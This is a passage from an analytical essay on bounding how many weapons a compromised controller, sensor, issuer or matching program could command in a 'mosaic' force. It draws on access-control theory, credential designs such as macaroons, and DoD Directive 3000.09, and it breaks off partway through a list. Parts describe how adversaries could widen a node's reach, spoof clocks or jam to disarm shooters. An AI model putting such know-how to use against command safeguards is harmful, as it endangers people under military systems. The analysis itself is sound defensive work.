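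The line also does not mark the point at which a person can no longer intervene. Clark and colleagues would eventually let the software send the orders for plans that commanders had approved, and software that does this is still narrow AI by their definition. A compromised program could then send orders that differed from the approved plan. Even a commander who had read the plan carefully would learn of the difference only from what the units did or reported.

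Existing tools could also approach the line gradually if developers added the three functions in CSBA's example one at a time. The first service in MASH recommended actions against a target, which is close to proposing a task, though battle managers still judged the results. If a later version passed those recommendations to the planning service and sent orders without anyone's approval, a false report from a single sensor could lead to an attack. The sensor's command reach would rise from 0 to as many as 12 shooters.

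## Does an unlisted configuration rule out a bound?

The matching software has the same command reach in every configuration, but a controller's reach depends on assignments that nobody can predict. That unpredictability does not by itself rule out setting an upper limit, before deployment, on what a compromised controller could command.

### The argument

The case for that conclusion has four premises:

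1. A node's command reach depends on the tasking relationships in force at the time.
2. In a mosaic force, people and software create those relationships during the operation, in response to events that nobody foresaw.
3. Nobody can therefore list the relationships before the force deploys.
4. Nobody can bound what nobody can list.

The argument is persuasive partly because static estimates start from a map of links, and here nobody can draw the map. The static estimate of 4 shooters for controller A is too low in more than a third of the 531,441 possible assignments. Guessing higher does not help much. A guess of 8 is too low in 2,049 assignments and a guess of 11 in only one, but a bound has to hold in every configuration, and an enemy who can influence the assignments might bring that one about.

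### Predicting, listing and describing

The premise that reach depends on current relationships is true of controllers but not of every node, with the matching software as an exception. A shooter may also carry out an old order from A after changing commander, so A's reach can depend on past relationships as well as current ones.

Unforeseen events will also shape a mosaic force, but its responses to them may be less surprising. In the earlier example, nobody could have known when jamming would cut shooters off from B, or that it would be shooters 7 and 8. But the software already had a rule for giving stranded shooters to a controller who could reach them. That rule produced the new relationship between A and shooter 7, and an assessor who has the rule can study what it allows. The premise is much stronger if officers invent rules during the operation, or if engineers change the software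 while the force is fighting.

Whether anyone can list the relationships depends on what the list is for. A short program could print all of the example force's possible assignments before it deploys, but it could not identify the one that will be in effect at 10:45. The force of 50 shooters mentioned earlier has far too many to print, but the rule that each shooter answers to one of ten controllers covers them all. If units that nobody has heard of can join the force, the assessor cannot make a list because even their names are unknown.

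### A maximum without a list

The premise that outcomes must be listed before they can be bounded is weak. Twelve ordinary dice can land in 2,176,782,336 ways, but no list is needed to show that their total never exceeds 72. The same reasoning gives the limit of 12 shooters for A.

A bound must be at least as large as the maximum of R(*i*, *g*), node *i*'s reach in configuration *g*, over all permitted configurations. The assessor can often find that maximum by reasoning about the rules that decide which configurations are permitted.

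A defender of the argument could reply that a bound of 12 is useless, since planners know it without any analysis. This is fair, but it changes the claim from "no bound exists" to "no bound smaller than the whole force exists". The new claim is true if any shooter may go to any controller, since one possible assignment gives A every shooter.

If the rules forbid some assignments, the maximum may be smaller. The assessor then has to work out which configurations the force could reach under those rules, possibly after a long series of changes. Computer scientists have studied almost exactly this problem since the 1970s.

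### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, considered shared computers on which one user can give another access to a file. They asked whether a particular right could ever reach someone who was not supposed to have it.

Their model records the current rights in a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, an active party such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, anything that a subject can have rights over. In the example force, the relevant rows are for the three controllers, and the columns are for the 12 shooters. A cell contains "task" if that controller may task that shooter. Under the fixed assignments, 12 of the 36 cells contain it.

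A fixed set of commands determines how the table can change. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a series of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command for reassigning a shooter might check that controller *x* may task shooter *s* and has named controller *y* as its stand-in, then delete *x*'s right to task *s* and give it to *y*.

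Harrison and colleagues let subjects use the commands in any order because nobody can predict the order in which rights change in real systems. The same is true of a mosaic force. They call a starting table unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands, however long, would enter that right into a cell that did not contain it. An assessor could similarly ask whether any series of reassignments would let A task shooter 9, without having to predict which series will occur.

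Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and starting table. Their proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a strip of cells and can always add another cell. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

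The proof turns any Turing machine into a set of commands. A separate subject represents each cell of the strip and "owns" the next subject, which keeps the cells in order. The rights a subject has over itself record the symbol in its cell, and one further right marks the machine's position and current state. When the machine needs another cell, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could answer every safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

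The 1976 definition doesn't quite match what a military assessor wants to know. It counts a right as leaked if it appears in any cell that was empty just before, so if shooter 1 moved from A to B and later came back, its return would count as a leak. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, compare each cell with the starting table instead, so shooter 1's return to A is not a leak. They also show that the question stays undecidable even for one named subject and one named object, such as controller A and shooter 9.

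Even in a system whose safety question is undecidable, A cannot task more than 12 of the original 12 shooters. Undecidability therefore does not rule out a bound on a node's reach, though it may seem to. An assessor may still be unable to find out whether the true maximum is 12 or smaller.

The result also doesn't rule out an answer for a particular force. Harrison and colleagues compare it to the problem of ambiguity in programming-language grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but a standard test proves many grammars unambiguous, and most programming languages have grammars that pass it. A military designer could similarly choose reassignment rules from a class with a known test.

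### Closed and open forces

A force is closed if no units can join it during the operation, and open if they can. The proof of undecidability depends on commands being able to create new subjects without limit. Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is decidable when no command can create a subject or an object. The table then has a fixed size and a finite number of possible arrangements of rights, so a program can in principle check every arrangement the commands can reach.

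The exploration may still take a long time. If any of the three controllers could have the right to task any of the 12 shooters, including shooters that another controller can also task, the 36 cells would allow 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion, tables. A computer could handle that many, but each additional controller adds 12 cells and multiplies the number by 4,096. Without creation, the safety question is PSPACE-complete. This means that a program can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but it is as hard as any problem with that property, and the known methods can take exponential time.

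A commander might argue that every real force is closed, because a country has only so many units. Harrison and colleagues make the same point about computers, since real machines limit how many objects anyone can create. They warn that this limit makes the question decidable but not easy. The limit is also less comforting for software than for ships, because a headquarters could easily add a hundred accounts or software agents in an afternoon, far faster than a navy could add destroyers.

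Harrison and colleagues found one class of rules that allows creation and keeps the question decidable. Every command in this class makes a single change, and for any given set of commands the time needed to decide grows only moderately with the size of the table. The class does not suit reassignment very well, because moving a shooter takes two changes, one to remove it from B and one to give it to A. Splitting the move into separate commands would leave a period in which both controllers or neither had the shooter. Harrison and colleagues considered the class unrealistic.

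If the commands are part of the problem and not fixed, deciding whether such a system is unsafe is NP-complete. An assessor who is shown a sequence of changes that breaks a bound can therefore check it quickly, but finding one may take a very long time. The original proof mistakenly ignored deletions; Tripunitara and Li found the error and supplied a correct proof. Harrison and colleagues thought there was probably no comparably short proof that an arbitrary system of this kind is safe. A military assessor would therefore find it easier to show that a claimed bound is wrong than to certify that it is right.

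Forbidding commanders to withdraw rights does not solve the problem either. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* summarises later work by Harrison and Ruzzo on systems in which nobody can delete anything. The question is still undecidable for these systems if commands may check two conditions, but becomes decidable if they check only one. The reassignment rule above checks two conditions, that the controller has the shooter and that it has named a stand-in.

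Bishop describes another model that allows creation, in which the question can still be answered under two restrictions: new subjects never have more rights than their creators, and the types of subject never form a loop. For example, if a headquarters can create a mobile command post, the post cannot create a headquarters, either directly or through other posts that it creates. Armed forces already follow something like the restriction on rights, because an officer cannot delegate authority that he doesn't have. A force could therefore admit some kinds of newcomer and still be possible to assess.

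### Take-grant systems

The take-grant model goes further and fixes all the rules for passing on rights. Lipton and Snyder introduced it in 1977, partly in response to the undecidability result. Snyder (1980) sets out its four rules in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. The model represents the system as a graph, in which an arrow from one node to another shows the rights the first has over the second.

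- Take: if A has a "take" right over B, A can copy any right that B has.
- Grant: if A has a "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- Create: an active node can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: an active node can give up any of its own rights.

Suppose that a plan lets A lend its shooters to B, and an assessor represents this by an arrow from A to B labelled "grant". B has the right to task shooter 7, and A has no right to take anything from B. It looks as though rights can travel only from A to B, but A can still get shooter 7 if B cooperates:

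1. A creates a new node, such as a shared account, with take and grant rights over it.
2. A gives B the grant right over the account.
3. B puts its right to task shooter 7 into the account.
4. A takes that right out of the account.

The direction of a take or grant arrow therefore doesn't matter between active nodes that cooperate. Any right that one of them has can eventually reach every other node in the same connected group, called an island. Rights can also travel between islands along bridges, which are certain paths through passive nodes. For example, a store of credentials would form a bridge if one controller could put rights into it and another could take them out.

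To find out whether A could ever task shooter 9, an assessor only needs to check whether such paths connect A to a node that has that right. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph. This remains true however many new nodes the active ones create, because a new node starts with no rights and cannot connect its creator to anything its creator could not already reach.

Suppose that in the example force a take or grant arrow connects A and B, and nothing connects either of them to C. A and B then form one island with eight shooters, and C forms another with four. However many times they pass rights around, A and B can task at most eight of the 12 original shooters, and C at most four. Finding these limits doesn't require listing any assignments.

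These maximums assume that every active node helps to spread the rights, but a blast-radius estimate usually concerns a single compromised node. Snyder worked out how many active nodes must act for a right to reach a particular place. In the four steps above, two must act, because B has to put its right into the account. If A had a take right over B, A could copy the right to task shooter 7 on its own.

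If only A is compromised, the grant arrow therefore leaves A with 4 shooters, while a take arrow gives it 8. The figure of 4 holds only if B can refuse A's requests. If B's software automatically carried out any valid request from A, B would take part without being compromised, and A would again reach 8. Snyder makes a similar allowance when he defines theft, in which a right reaches a new node although none of its original holders gives it away. He lets those holders take part in other ways because they might be tricked into it.

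An allied unit joining the operation fits the model less well, because it arrives with its own shooters and perhaps with existing links to several controllers, while a node made under the create rule starts with nothing. If an allied command post joined with take or grant arrows to both A and C, it would merge the two islands, and C's maximum would rise from 4 to 12 plus whatever the ally brought. The assessor could quickly recalculate the maximums, but only if they knew the ally had arrived. The rules also contain no conditions, so they cannot represent an authority that exists only while B is out of contact.

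### Freezing some of the lists

Many organisations control some access decisions tightly and delegate others to people on the spot. In *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005) analyse systems that allow this kind of delegation. They show that a computer can efficiently answer most of the questions they consider about what access could later become possible.

The model uses roles, which are named lists of members. Each party defines its own roles and can add a member by name, everyone in another party's role, everyone who belongs to both of two roles, or everyone whom the members of a certain role have chosen. An assessor then marks some roles as unable to grow and some as unable to shrink. All the others may change in any way.

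This lets an assessor calculate an upper bound for each role, the set of parties that could become members in some reachable state. The largest possible state would contain infinitely many statements, so Li and colleagues add one imaginary party to stand for every outsider and let each unrestricted role contain everybody. They then use simple logical rules to work out who could get into the restricted roles. The time needed grows at most with the cube of the policy's size, so doubling the policy multiplies the work by at most about eight.

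Suppose each shooter in the example force has a role containing the nodes whose orders it obeys. Shooters 1 to 4 obey only A. Shooters 5 to 8 obey B and any deputy B names, and shooters 9 to 12 obey C and any deputy C names. B and C may name deputies at any time during the operation. A headquarters outside the force keeps a list of approved deputies, and nobody can change the list until the operation is over. The table shows the most shooters each node could ever task under three versions of the rules.

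| Rule for deputies | A | B | C | A sensor or a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B may name anyone; C may name only approved nodes (B and C) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| B and C may name only approved nodes (B and C) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B and C may name only approved nodes (A, B and C) | 12 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

All of these numbers are available before the force deploys, although nobody knows which deputies B and C will name, or when. In the earlier example, A took over shooters 7 and 8 when jamming cut them off from B. The middle row rules this out and gives A a bound of 4, a third of the force. The last row allows it again and raises A's bound to 12.

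The method also covers an alliance whose members do not control one another's lists. Li and colleagues describe an organisation that treats its own roles as fixed and assumes that outsiders' roles may change in any way. A headquarters could likewise assume that an ally's roster may change in any way. If its shooters obeyed everyone on that roster, the upper bound would include any node the ally might add, but if they obeyed only those also on the headquarters' own list, the ally could not extend the bound by adding nodes.

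Another problem with an open force is that nobody knows the names of the units that will join. For a similar reason, Li and colleagues call it unnatural to list everyone who should never have access. In their example, a company's managers have access to a resource and can pass that access on only to employees. An outsider named Eve could gain access if the company hired her as a manager, and nobody can list every future employee. But the company can still guarantee that everyone with access is an employee.

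For a military force, the equivalent would be a guarantee that every node able to task a shooter also belongs to some other category, such as posts with a qualified officer on duty. This is harder to check. A computer can do it quickly for the simplest kinds of rule. If the rules allow "belongs to both roles" conditions, the problem becomes coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. If they instead allow roles chosen by the members of another role, it is PSPACE-complete. With both features it is still decidable, but Li and colleagues could not establish exactly how hard it is. They suggest combining approximate methods that together might settle most practical cases.

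The method assumes static restrictions, so whether a role may grow cannot depend on what is happening at the time. An authority that a mosaic unit holds only when isolated would break this assumption. Counting that authority as always active, as suggested earlier, might make the upper bound too high but never too low.

The model's other limit is that its roles can require membership of other roles but cannot require that a controller have fewer than five shooters. Suppose the matching software moves shooters around and always leaves each controller with exactly four. Any of the 12 shooters could come under A at some time, so the method would give A an upper bound of 12. That is A's greatest cumulative reach, but it is three times its greatest momentary reach. To justify a momentary bound of 4, an assessor would have to rely on the software never assigning a fifth shooter, a rule the model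 does not include.

### Where the comparison with computers fails

All of these models assume fixed rules for changing rights. Harrison and colleagues allow any finite set of commands, but nobody can add to the set once the system is running. In a war, a commander might decide at short notice that pilots may obey controllers from another service, or an engineer might install new matching software. An assessor could include such changes if they had to come from an approved list. If officers may write any rule they like, the only remaining limit is the number of units.

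The theory can also be too pessimistic because it ignores time limits. Its test is whether a right could ever reach a node, in any number of steps, but an operation ends after hours or weeks. In the earlier schedule, where A exchanged two shooters every 30 minutes, A could not have commanded more than 8 different shooters within an hour of the start. An assessor who ignored time would put the limit at 12. Bounds based on the pace of reassignment need a reliable limit on that pace, and commanders will probably want to be able to increase it in an emergency.

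A larger gap is that an access matrix records which nodes are entitled to task a shooter, while command reach depends on whose orders the shooter would carry out. If the crew of shooter 9 obeyed any message that appeared to come from C, an enemy could direct it without having any right in the matrix. Bishop calls a model "safe" if its rules cannot lead to a forbidden transfer, and a system "secure" only if its model is safe and the real system correctly implements it. Proofs of safety are much more common than proofs of security, because it is hard to show that a complicated system does what its model describes.

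A similar gap appears when a sensor's reports automatically become orders, because the rules for passing on rights would not account for the sensor's influence. Bishop's version of the take-grant model has separate rules for information flow, which cover cases such as one node leaving a message where another will read it. An assessor could use these rules to trace where a sensor's reports might go, but would still have to find out which reports become orders without anyone checking them.

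### The repaired argument

These results support a narrower argument than the original:

1. The largest command reach a node could have depends on which tasking relationships the rules permit, whether or not they ever occur.
2. If the rules permit every relationship, the only bound is the number of shooters in the force, and an open force may not have even that.
3. A smaller bound needs rules that forbid some relationships, and these may be relationships the force would want in an emergency.
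4. Such a bound limits a compromised node only if other nodes obey the rules whatever that node does.

An assessment made before deployment can therefore bound a node's command reach, but a bound that is both much smaller than the force and reliably enforced is hard to find. Unpredictability alone does not rule out a bound. In the middle row of the table, B and C can name their deputies at any moment and for any reason, and A's bound is still 4.

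An open force can also have such a bound. Suppose an allied battery with six shooters joins the example force, bringing the total to 18. If any controller may task any shooter, A's maximum rises from 12 to 18. If the new shooters obey only their own commander, and the other rules are those of the middle row, A's maximum stays at 4, and would stay at 4 if ten more batteries joined on the same terms.

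But the figure of 4 depends on what happens inside other nodes. Shooters 5 to 12 have to check the headquarters' list before they obey a deputy, even when they are jammed and out of contact. An adversary must not be able to add A to that list. And if all 12 shooters carry out whatever the matching software sends, a compromised copy of the software could pass on A's orders as if they came from B.

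## Limits written into the rules of tasking

Designers could deliberately set limits like the one the list of approved deputies placed on controller A. They would choose the tasking rules first, then work out the most that any node could command under them. The main candidates are a closed pool, a cap on shooters per controller, a ban on passing authority onward, grants of authority that expire, and a second approver for large attacks.

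### A closed pool

The matching software can assign only the units in its pool. If headquarters fixes the pool before the operation and nobody can add to it, the software's command reach cannot exceed the pool's size. A pool of all 12 shooters gives the limit that planners already had. If headquarters instead puts shooters 1 to 8 in a pool for A and B and leaves 9 to 12 permanently with C, which takes nothing from the pool, the software, A and B can each reach at most 8 shooters, and C can reach at most 4. These limits hold only if shooters 9 to 12 ignore anything the software sends them.

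Under the process Clark and colleagues propose, the commander chooses the pool during the mission, so an assessor could rely only on an outer limit to the pool that no commander can exceed.

That outer limit may not hold after heavy losses. If an enemy destroyed six of the eight shooters in the pool, the commanders at A and B would want some of C's, and an officer with the power to reopen the pool would probably do so. The assessor should therefore count any likely reserve from the start. Closing the pool also doesn't limit how many of its units can go to one place, so all eight could still go to A.

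### A cap on each controller

A cap limits how many shooters one controller may have at a time. With 12 shooters and three controllers, 4 is the lowest cap that leaves every shooter with a controller. It permits 34,650 of the 531,441 possible assignments, and controller A has exactly 4 shooters in all of them.

With a cap that tight, if an enemy destroys A, neither B nor C may take over its shooters. To keep N shooters under command after losing k of its m controllers, a force needs a cap of at least N/(m − k). In the example force, this gives 4 if planners expect to lose no controller, 6 if they expect to lose one, and 12, which is no cap at all, if they expect to lose two. A cap of 6 halves the worst case for a compromised controller and still lets the force keep every shooter under command if any one of the three controllers is destroyed.

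Caps limit reach at any one moment but not total reach over time, as the half-hourly swaps described earlier showed. They also need the rule that cancels a shooter's old orders when it changes commander.

### Keeping the check away from the node it limits

A cap enforced by controller A's own software gives no protection once A is compromised. If the matching software enforces the cap instead, it still limits A but fails if the matching software is compromised. The check has to run on a node that the attacker does not control, and the weapon is the best place for it because every order must end up there. A relay could also refuse orders, but in a network that routes around jamming, an order might never pass through that relay.

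Shooter 5 can check whether A may task it, but it has no information about how many other shooters A has, so it cannot enforce A's cap. One solution is for an office at headquarters, the issuer, to sign a grant for each pairing of a controller and a shooter, and to withhold any grant that would put A over its cap. The shooters ignore anyone without a grant. An enemy that takes over A then has no influence over either the issuer's check or the shooters' check.

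Designers can also choose limits that need no counting. Suppose each shooter carries a fixed list of the two controllers it may obey: A and B for shooters 1 to 4, B and C for 5 to 8, and C and A for 9 to 12. Each controller appears on eight lists, so none can reach more than eight shooters, and no shooter needs to contact anyone to enforce this.

Either method depends on the weapons running the check correctly. If all 12 shooters use the same software, one fault in it could remove the limit from all of them at once. Real systems may also lack such checks, as the Army found with access controls in an early version of its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2).

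### Credentials that a holder can only narrow

Shooters in a mosaic force would often have to check a grant while jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a credential that would suit this, though they designed it for sharing access to cloud services. A macaroon is a message with a list of conditions and a code at the end. The code is a short string that a keyed hash function computes from a secret key and a text. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work back from it to the key.

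Suppose that engineers install a secret key in shooter 5 before it deploys and that the issuer has a copy. A grant for B would then work like this:

1. The issuer writes "permission to task shooter 5" and hashes it with the secret key to produce a first code.
2. It adds the condition "only before 12:00" and hashes that with the first code as the key, which produces a second code.
3. It sends controller B the text, the condition and the second code, but not the first.
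4. B wants a deputy to handle air defence, so B adds "only against aircraft", hashes it with the second code, and passes on the text, both conditions and the resulting third code.
5. When the deputy sends an order, shooter 5 starts from its own key, recomputes the three codes and compares the last with the one it has received. It then checks the order against its clock and the type of target.

The deputy cannot delete "only against aircraft", because a grant without that condition needs the second code, which the deputy has never had. For the same reason, B cannot extend the deadline. Anyone can add a condition, but only the issuer and the shooter can remove one. An assessor therefore only has to examine what the issuer signs, since every later version allows the same or less.

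Each shooter should have a different key, so that an enemy who captured shooter 5 could forge grants only for shooter 5. With a single shared key, an enemy who captured one launcher could forge grants for the whole force. Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it, but the issuer can prevent this by adding a condition such as "only for orders signed by B".

That condition also bars B from passing its authority onward. This prevents anyone from building a chain of deputies that headquarters doesn't know about, and when operators remove B, every use of its grants ends. But B can still sign whatever a would-be deputy asks it to sign, so the condition doesn't limit who can influence how B uses its authority.

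The bar would also have prevented the crew of shooter 10 from taking command of shooters 11 and 12 when jamming isolated them. To allow that, the issuer would have to grant the crew authority in advance.

### How long a grant should last

Nobody can withdraw a grant from a shooter that is out of contact, so expiry has to do the work. In the half-hourly schedule, two shooters leave A and two join it every 30 minutes. Suppose that the released shooters never hear of their release, either because of jamming or because the message was supposed to pass through A. In the worst case the issuer has renewed their grants just before the swap, so they go on obeying A for the grant's full life of L minutes. A can then task its four current shooters and all those it has released in the last L minutes:

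A's reach = min(12, 4 + 2L/30)

The formula holds when L is a multiple of 30. For other values, L/30 should be rounded up. Grants shorter than 30 minutes therefore shorten the peak but do not lower it below 6. With five-minute grants, A would have six shooters for the first five minutes after each swap and four for the rest of the half hour.

Short grants have the opposite problem. Suppose the issuer renews every grant at 10:30, and jamming then cuts the issuer off from the whole force from 10:40 until noon. B can still talk to shooter 5, but once the grant expires, shooter 5 is not allowed to obey B.

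| Life of a grant | Most shooters A can task if releases fail to arrive | Time shooter 5 has no valid commander |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 60 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 30 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 10 | None |
| 120 minutes | 12 | None |

The jamming lasts 80 minutes, so only the two longer grants keep shooter 5 available, but they also let a compromised A reach most or all of the force. An enemy who knew that grants lasted 30 minutes could jam for longer than that and disarm the force for as long as the jammer survived, without taking over any node. A mosaic force is supposed to have its greatest advantage when communications fail, and short grants would take that advantage away.

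Frequent renewal also requires more transmissions, while Clark and colleagues want units to reduce their electronic emissions so that the enemy finds it harder to understand the force. Keeping grants current for 12 shooters takes at least 6 renewals an hour if each grant lasts two hours, 24 if it lasts half an hour and 144 if it lasts five minutes. If headquarters renewed the grants by one-way broadcast, the shooters would not have to transmit, but the issuer would not know which of them had received it.

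Some designs reduce the trade-off. A grant could narrow before it expires, allowing any task for the first 30 minutes and only defence against incoming missiles for the next 90. A could then attack with at most 6 shooters, though it could still misuse all 12 in defence. In another design, a shooter would drop its old commander as soon as it received a newer grant. An enemy would then have to block B's grant as well as the release message.

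The issuer could also count every unexpired grant against A's cap, including those of shooters that have left. The cap would then hold even if no release message arrived. With a cap of 6 and 30-minute grants, the half-hourly swaps could continue as before, because A's 4 current shooters and the 2 it has just released add up to 6. With two-hour grants and the same cap, A could receive two new shooters at 10:30 and then no more until 12:30.

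All of these rules rely on the shooter's clock. If an enemy set the shooters' clocks back by an hour, 30-minute grants would last 90 minutes and A's largest reach would rise from 6 to 10. Many military systems take the time from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can fake, so a shooter needs an internal clock that cannot be set back.

### A second approver

Headquarters might let a controller use up to four shooters on its own authority and require another officer's signature to use more. Macaroons can carry this kind of condition. The holder satisfies it by attaching a proof from a named third party, and the shooter can check the proof without contacting that party.

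An enemy can get around a threshold by splitting an attack into smaller ones. If A had all 12 shooters, for example, it could order three attacks of four. Preventing this requires counting the shooters across separate orders, which again no single shooter can do. A simpler rule would always require two signatures for the most destructive types of weapon. A single compromised controller would then have a reach of 0 over those weapons in every configuration.

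Requiring two officers to approve increases the need for communication. If each can contact a shooter 80 per cent of the time, and their outages are independent, both can do so only 64 per cent of the time. Allowing any two of three officers to approve raises this to about 90 per cent, which is better than relying on one officer, and an enemy would still have to take over two of them. Outages are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because one jammer can silence several neighbouring posts.

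Signatures also help against the matching software. If a commander signs the exact text of an order and the shooter checks the signature, the software that delivers the order cannot change the target. It could still propose a hostile plan that the commander might sign.

American doctrine may be moving away from approval in advance. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, and the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The change matters most when communications fail, because an attack that needs approval does not go ahead if the approver loses contact, while an attack that a person only monitors goes ahead unless that person can get a message through. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational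 decisions.

### When the issuer is compromised

An enemy who controls the issuer can sign any grant, so caps, expiry dates and bars on onward delegation all fail. Only the rules that shooters check from their own memory still work. The table compares shooters that trust every grant from the issuer with shooters that also keep the fixed lists of two controllers. It assumes that the cap is 4, release is prompt, and the controller named in the grant signs every order.

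| Compromised nodes | Reach if shooters trust every grant | Reach if shooters also check their lists |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| Issuer | 12 | 0 |
| Issuer and A | 12 | 8 |

The lists prevent a compromised issuer from inventing a controller and sending orders in its name. The issuer has to find a real controller to work with, and even then it cannot reach four of the shooters. The zero in the last column covers only hostile orders. A compromised issuer could still leave all 12 shooters without a commander by withholding renewals.

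The lists shift the risk to whoever can edit them. If a software update can rewrite a shooter's list remotely, the update service becomes another issuer, with a reach of 12. Headquarters could require a technician to make changes at the launcher, which would protect the lists well but make them almost impossible to alter during a battle.

### What the limits cost

Supporters of mosaic warfare have a serious objection to these rules. Clark and colleagues argue that better versions of today's forces would give the United States only a narrow and short-lived advantage, and they seek a lasting one in recombination. Every pairing that a rule forbids reduces the advantage from recombination. The rules are also most restrictive after heavy losses, when a commander most needs an unusual combination. With a cap of 6, losing B and C would leave six working shooters idle even though a healthy controller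 remained. A force at war is certain to lose nodes, but an enemy may never take one over.

Some limits reduce adaptability more than others, and for the fixed lists the reduction can be counted. In the table, any controller can use any of the 6 sensors, and only the number of controllers on each shooter's list varies.

| Controllers on each list | Possible kill chains | Complexity score | Largest reach of one controller | Shooters idle if one controller is lost | Shooters idle if two are lost |
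|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 4.3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 144 | 5.0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 216 | 5.4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra name per list adds 72 chains and adds 4 shooters to the largest reach, so variety and danger grow together. Resilience does not grow with them, because a second name on each list already keeps every shooter under command after the loss of any one controller, and a third helps only if the force loses two.

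The table overstates how well the lists perform because it assumes that the surviving controllers can contact everyone. In the earlier example, jamming cut shooters 7 and 8 off from B while A could still reach them. Their lists contain only B and C, so they could not join A and would take no part in the fight unless C could contact them.

An emergency override would solve this problem, but if it worked by radio, the enemy could exploit it too, and the assessor would have to count every shooter it could release. A switch that the crew operates by hand is safer because a hostile node elsewhere cannot reach it, but a mosaic force would have many uncrewed launchers with nobody to operate the switch.

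The reply to the objection seems strong for a force that expects to lose a controller now and then, because moderate limits hamper it little. It is much weaker for a force that expects to lose most of its controllers, since any limit tight enough to contain a compromised surviving controller would also prevent that controller from using the remaining weapons.

### Directive 3000.09

The closest existing American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new version had appeared by the end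 of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian account of Washington Post reporting, so the 2023 text was still current.

The directive requires testing to show that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will complete its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or ask the operator for more input. This resembles a grant of authority with an expiry time and a boundary, which the weapon itself enforces, as it should.

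But the limit applies to each attack, not to the number of weapons that one node may direct. If an enemy used A to launch all 12 shooters, each could still stay within its time and area limits. The commander sets those limits, so if an enemy impersonated the commander, the weapon would follow the enemy's limits. The directive addresses such interference separately by requiring cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the potential harm.

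It is unclear whether these rules cover a weapon system assembled during a mission. Suppose that at 10:40 someone connects an unarmed drone, the matching software and shooter 5, whose missile normally attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The drone picks out a vehicle, the software assigns the missile, and nobody chooses the target. The combination fits the directive's description of an autonomous weapon system, one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". But when the parts are considered separately, the directive exempts unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, and the missile is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review.

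The answer depends on whether the combination counts as a "weapon system", a term the directive leaves the department's dictionary to define. If it does not, each part can pass its own review without anyone reviewing the whole. If it does, three senior officials have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, but a combination formed at 10:40 has no such stages. Regional commanders must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that needs this approval without getting it. Under a strict reading, the rule therefore forbids the new connection until the officials approve it.

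The senior review does not apply to weapons that defend crewed ships, aircraft or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and the targets are equipment, not people. This exemption covers networked defences, so it might apply to much of a mosaic force's missile defence. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on the notification of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

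Testing raises a similar problem. When engineers change a system after its initial operational tests, the Pentagon's test director can require further tests of each new "operating state", or status the system can be in. If every assignment of shooters to controllers counted as a state, testing the example force at one minute per assignment would take just over a year of nonstop work. Testers would have to examine the assignment rules instead.

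In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the new version should settle the question by widening the definition to cover any software that can select targets and direct weapons without further human intervention, as well as the munitions themselves. They point out that software could already meet the existing test, which is about what the human does and not what the system is made of. The matching software would then need approval before fielding, which is feasible because its reach hardly depends on the assignments. However, their proposal doesn't limit how many weapons one program may direct, and their main aim is to get such software into service faster. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, favours a smaller revision but also doubts that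 the present categories suit platforms that use AI in new ways.

International rules are no stricter on this point. RTVI reports that in early September American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements from a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons, including one that a person check any target chosen by AI before a strike. The text is advisory for now, and governments will discuss its future in Geneva in November.

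Trump's memorandum comes closer to the subject of command reach when it tells the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The 2023 directive deals mostly with whether a person exercises judgement over the use of force, and much less with which person has the right to. If the department made the memorandum's phrase a technical requirement, weapons could meet it by refusing any order, from a person or a program, that arrives without a valid grant of authority.

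## Reassessing reach while the operation runs

A limit written into the tasking rules gives the most that a node could ever command, which is often well above what it commands at a given hour. Headquarters could get a closer figure by keeping a live map of who may task whom and recalculating each node's command reach whenever the map changed. A computer can count 12 shooters almost instantly, but getting correct information to it is much harder, especially when the enemy is jamming.

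### What a live map has to contain

To keep controller A's reach up to date in the example force, an assessor would need to know four things at all times:

- every grant still in force, with its controller, its shooter, the tasks it allows and its expiry time
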